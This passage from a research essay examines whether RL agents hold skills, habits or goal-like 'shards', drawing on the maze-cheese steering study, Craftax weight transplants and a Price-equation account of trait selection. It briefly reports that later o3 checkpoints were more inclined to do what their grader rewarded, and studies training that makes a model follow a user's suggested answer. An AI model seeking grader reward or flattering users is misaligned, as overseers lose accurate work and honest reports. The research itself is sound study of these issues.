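A similar test is possible in the four rooms. Suppose an agent chooses among hallway options by their stored values, Q(s,o), and the north hallway has always given a high reward. The experimenters put the agent directly in that hallway and penalize it for being there. This lowers the values stored for the hallway, but the stored value of choosing that option from a distant cell stays the same until the agent makes the trip again. If the agent is then returned to the distant cell with learning switched off, it heads for the hallway as before. A planner like the one in DADS would change course at once if it received the new reward function.

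The type of learning algorithm doesn't settle the matter, however. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained agents to forage for food through "model-free" learning, which uses no explicit model to predict the results of an agent's actions. The agents learned to remember food patches and showed signs of planning ahead, although one might expect model-free agents to have only habits. The researchers could detect these signs only with methods borrowed from neuroscience.

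Devaluation also has to change what the agent itself values. An agent that keeps looking for juice after its designers set the reward to zero, as in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, might be acting out of habit, or it might have come to value juice for its own sake. The illness in the rat experiment, by contrast, changes the rat's own response to the pellets. A network with fixed weights and no memory may be unable to learn that an outcome has gone bad, in which case its persistence is weak evidence about its aims.

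### When nothing asks for the skill

Devaluation cannot identify a competence, because the result depends on what calls the skill. If a planner calls the hallway skill and the hallway loses its value, the planner stops calling it. The agent's behavior is goal-directed, but the skill itself hasn't changed and never encoded a preference for the hallway. If a habit calls the same skill, the behavior persists after the hallway loses its value.

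Identifying a competence therefore requires a further test, in which the experimenter removes every outside request for the skill, leaves the situation in place, and gives the agent something else worth doing.

| Unit | Its outcome loses value | Its usual route is blocked | Nothing requests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Depends on what calls it | May find another route | Stays idle |
| Habit | Continues | Repeats the usual movements | Starts in the usual situation |
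| Outcome-directed tendency | Weakens | Finds another route if it can | Starts, and competes with other aims |

A competence and an outcome-directed tendency can give the same results in the first two tests. Only the last column reliably separates them.

### Cheese and the top-right corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), supervised by Turner, conducted the main search for shards in a trained agent. Their paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studies a network from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. That earlier paper treats a capability as roughly an understanding of how the environment works, and a goal as something that corresponds to the reward function.

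The network has 3.5 million parameters and receives only a small image of the maze. It learned with PPO over 200 million steps in 100,000 mazes. The cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five squares, and reaching it earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. Going to the cheese was therefore almost the same as going to the corner, just as getting the coin was almost the same as reaching the end of the level in CoinRun.

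When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent went to it in some mazes, passed it on the way to the corner in others, and occasionally reached neither. Mini and colleagues examined 5,239 mazes with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. Always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese was right 71.4 percent of the time. A statistical model was right 82.4 percent of the time, using the distance from the corner to the cheese and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in a straight line and in steps.

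The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even among mazes with equally long paths. An agent that considered only path length would ignore it, so seeing cheese nearby seems to attract this one. In shard theory, this is called contextual activation. The model still got about one maze in six wrong. The pattern was mostly the same in more than a dozen networks trained with the cheese in regions of different sizes.

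*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies the same problem on a larger scale, with over 100 training sequences and more than 250 unfamiliar environments. It also emphasizes the role of salient features.

### Editing the maze network

Mini and colleagues then looked inside the network. A layer about halfway through has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. They inspected the channels by eye and found 11 with high values where the cheese was.

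To test these channels, they replaced the values with ones recorded in a different maze. If the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the replacement changed the agent's most likely move at the decision square in 11 percent of 200 mazes. If the cheese was in a different place, the move changed in 40 percent. The channels therefore affect behavior mainly by encoding the position of the cheese, but they also carry some other information.

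Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 values, in channel 55, to 5.5 also often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze and past the real cheese. To measure the effect, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and computed the typical per-step probability of the moves leading straight to the target. In 13-by-13 mazes, this probability averaged 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all 11. At 0.65 per step, an agent has about a 1 percent chance of making ten correct moves in a row, though it could still arrive after a detour. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

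They also recorded the layer's values in a maze with and without cheese and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting it made moves toward the cheese much less likely, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the agent to that corner, but subtracting it had no effect. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector produced both effects.

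Cheese-seeking passes the trigger check, which DIAYN's skills fail. The network seeks cheese without receiving a skill label or an instruction to do so. Cheese-seeking also influences the network's choices, because it competes with corner-seeking at the decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split.

The evidence on direction is weaker. The agent finds its way to cheese in unfamiliar mazes, but these mazes have exactly one path between any two squares. Blocking that path would make the cheese unreachable, so we can't test whether the agent would take another. On reinforcement, Mini and colleagues could not see which rewards had strengthened which channels, because they studied only the finished network and training had rewarded trips to the cheese and to the corner alike.

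### Wanting cheese or seeing it

Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as part of a circuit for the goal of reaching cheese, but the channels may represent only the cheese's location. Telling a thirsty person that the juice is in the kitchen changes where they go, but not how much they want juice.

Two results fit this interpretation well. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as making the network unable to see the cheese. Adding the vector had no effect, which makes sense if the network already sees the cheese. If the vector represented the strength of a desire, adding it should have made the agent seek cheese more often, unless the desire was already at its maximum.

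Beren Millidge raised a similar possibility in *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory*. A network could use most of its computation to process its input, rather than contain subnetworks that compete over what the agent does. It would compare the present state with states that led to reward, select one action and carry out only that action. Any separate units would be perceptual, each producing a different interpretation of the scene.

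In Millidge's other alternative, the circuits are so tightly coupled that there are no separate units to find. Each reward then adjusts the whole network, slightly changing the probability of every action. Millidge considered the evidence mixed. In the image classifier InceptionV1, detectors for curves feed into detectors for fur, which feed into detectors for dogs, and the layers are heavily intertwined. Researchers have found more independent circuits in transformers, the type of network behind language models. But there were almost no studies of large networks trained with policy gradients, the kind shard theory is mostly about.

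The maze results count against the strongest version of the single-circuit view. If every part of the network depended on every other part, one would expect two simultaneous edits to disrupt each other, and they did not. But the network isn't neatly modular either, because it tracks the cheese in at least 11 channels and in other places that the researchers did not find.

Turner thinks the project did find shards. He takes the channels to be subshards, the smaller circuits that make up a shard, and considers it significant that editing channels 55 and 42 had different effects. This answers the single-circuit view better than the perceptual one, since the two channels could also be two ways of detecting cheese.

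A more decisive edit would change how strongly the agent seeks cheese without changing its estimate of where the cheese is. To check that the estimate is intact, the experimenter could train a simple classifier to read the cheese's position from the network's later layers.

### Transplanting weights in Craftax

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) looked for goals in an agent with a wider range of tasks. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained with PPO for a billion steps to play Craftax, where it earned rewards for achievements such as crafting tools and killing monsters.

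The search for an explicit goal began with probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's activations. They were used to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that received only the agent's observations. For example, if an agent has wood and is standing beside a crafting table, its next move is fairly obvious. The probes' accuracy was therefore not evidence that the activations encoded an explicit goal, and using the probes to edit the activations did not change what the agent pursued.

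Changing the weights worked better. The experiment fine-tuned copies of the agent on 12 different rewards, such as one for killing cows and another for making torches. It then transplanted only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to do as well on the new reward as the fully fine-tuned copy. When the agent received the weights for two rewards at once, it usually pursued both.

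The post compares these weights to shards that activate under certain conditions. Fine-tuning on coal, for instance, may only strengthen existing heuristics for gathering coal. The post reports no sign that the weights evaluate long-term plans, and it contrasts this agent with another model-free agent that learned to plan using bidirectional search.

The result suggests that competence and tendency can be partly separated within one network. The original agent could already gather wood and fight, and a few hundred weights are unlikely to contain all the skills for making a torch. The transplant more likely changed how readily the agent used abilities it already had. The transplanted weights would then be similar to a selector, although the designers did not build one.

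Transplanting the weights shows that a tendency can be added in a small number of weights, but not that the original agent's tendencies were stored that way. The transplanted weights came from new training on a new reward, and the fine-tuning penalized changes to the weights, which encourages small, concentrated changes whether or not the original network was modular. It would be stronger evidence of an existing shard if removing a few weights made the agent lose interest in cows but left it able to kill one when it needed food.

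### How training makes a trait more common

If shards form through reinforcement, a theory of how reinforcement changes behavior should help predict which ones form. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it on several models and training setups.

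A separate paper published shortly before it shows how this kind of accounting can work. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give each response a score s for some trait, such as agreeing with the user. T is the average score, and ω is the factor by which a training update multiplies the probability of a response. The change in the average is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

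Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the update tends to favor responses with the trait. The last term covers changes in the score of the same response, and is zero for any trait that can be judged from the response alone. Biologists know this equation as the Price equation, which describes how a trait changes from one generation to the next.

Suppose half of a model's responses have the trait, and an update multiplies the probability of those responses by 1.2 and the probability of the rest by 0.8. The covariance between having the trait and the multiplier is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the trait's frequency rises from 50 to 60 percent. The trait can spread this way whenever responses with it happen to earn more reward, even if the reward has nothing to do with the trait.

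Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the prompt included a suggested answer. They rewarded only correct answers and varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10 to 90 percent of the time. The equation closely tracked changes in how often a wrong suggestion swayed the model. This mainly confirms that the covariance can be estimated from samples, because the equation is true of any update. The equation also holds regardless of how the network produces a trait, so it can't show whether the network contains separate shards.

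The equation also applies to how often a skill starts. Let s be 1 when the label is z = 3 and 0 otherwise. The covariance is zero in DIAYN because its skill distribution is fixed, but can be positive in VIC, where training also changes p(z).

### What varied training does to context-bound units

*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. The model divides an agent's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on local skills. Each approach improves with practice, and some of the improvement carries over to other environments.

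If an agent spends 10,000 episodes in one environment, a local skill can benefit from all of them. If the agent divides them equally among 100 environments, each local skill gets 100, but a strategy that carries over perfectly can still benefit from all 10,000. In the model's simulations, reward-seeking could come to dominate even if it was very rare at first, as long as training was varied enough. This result assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as local skills do. The model also assumes that practicing a local skill doesn't help the agent when it reasons about reward, which the post calls probably unrealistic.

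On this account, varied training should weaken units that are useful in only one setting, such as a tendency to go to the top-right corner, but it need not produce an agent without shards. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) uses "cognitive pattern" to mean a computation that influences an AI's actions and that certain contexts can activate. A tendency to look for what a grader wants would fit this definition even if it activated in every graded task. The prediction is therefore about the range of contexts that activate a unit, and a wide range of contexts can activate a shard.

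Varied training can also preserve narrow units. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that alternating between training objectives can produce generalists, context-dependent policies, or repeated changes of strategy. The outcome depends partly on how easily the model can tell the environments apart, since a model that does so easily presumably has less need for a single strategy that suits them all.

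The evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that versions of o3 from later in training were more inclined to do what their grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. The replication did not vary training diversity, so it doesn't test the prediction directly.

A strategy can also work across environments without being a motive. A reader of *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic probably generalizes well and isn't reward-seeking. The same is true of walking or taking a detour. Varied training could therefore leave an agent with broad competences and a selector that determines when to use them, which is the arrangement researchers build by hand in skill discovery.

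### An experiment on a DIAYN agent

A DIAYN agent suits a direct test because the experimenter knows exactly what normally calls each skill. The four-rooms environment is a good setting because its hallways connect the rooms in a ring, so if the experimenter closes one hallway, the agent can still go around the other way.

The agent would learn four skills, with a discriminator that receives only its position, and the experimenter would keep the training runs in which each skill settles in a different room. The policy would also observe which hallways are open and which of four colored lamps are lit. Training would mix two kinds of episodes:

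- **Skill episodes:** The agent receives a label z and the usual pseudo-reward, with every hallway open. For half of the agents, the paired group, each label always comes with the same lamp. For the control group, a random lamp is lit.
- **Token episodes:** The label is blank and the lamps are off. The agent earns a reward for reaching a token in a random cell, and one hallway is sometimes closed.

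The token episodes matter because a standard DIAYN policy has never received a blank label, so its response to one could be meaningless. They also give the agent something else to do and teach it to take detours. If it later fails to go around a closed hallway, it is less likely to be because it generally can't take detours.

After training, the experimenter would freeze the weights, leave the label blank and put a token within reach. The three tests are lighting one lamp, lighting it with the usual hallway to its room closed, and lighting two lamps whose rooms lie in different directions.

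| Test | Competence | Habit | Outcome-directed tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lamp | Goes to the token | Begins the usual movements | Goes to the lamp's room, at some cost in tokens |
| One lamp, usual hallway closed | Goes to the token | Pushes against the closed hallway | Takes the other way around |
| Two lamps | Goes to the token | Begins one set of movements, or wavers | Reaches one of the rooms, more often the nearer |

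The experimenter could measure influence by moving one of the tokens. Suppose that with the lamps off, the agent chooses equally often between two tokens at the same distance, one in the red room. If the other token has to be six steps closer to restore the even split when the red lamp is on, the lamp is worth about six steps to the agent. For a competence, this value would be near zero.

The control group should behave as the competence column predicts, because nothing in its training connects a situation with a skill. The paired group is harder to predict because its policy could ignore the lamps, since the label already contains the same information, or it could learn to rely on both.

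If the lamps do affect the paired agents, a skeptic could say that each lamp has become a second label, so the skill still runs only on request. This objection is serious because a skill called by a label could also take the other route. One improvement would be to replace the lamps with a feature of the rooms themselves, such as a colored floor that the agent can see from a distance. The cue would then be part of the outcome, like the cheese in the maze and the juice for the baby, and it would be less natural to call it an instruction.

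Devaluation could come last, since it requires changing the weights. The experimenter would place the agent in one room, penalize it there, and then test it from a starting point far from that room. To check that the penalty hadn't merely disrupted the network, the experimenter would give other copies of the agent the same penalty in a different room.

The DIAYN paper (Eysenbach et al.) and the VALOR paper (Achiam et al.) do not report these tests. The maze study comes closest because it put two tendencies in conflict without any label, but its mazes had no second route to try. It isn't clear whether anyone has run all of these tests together on an agent with discovered skills.
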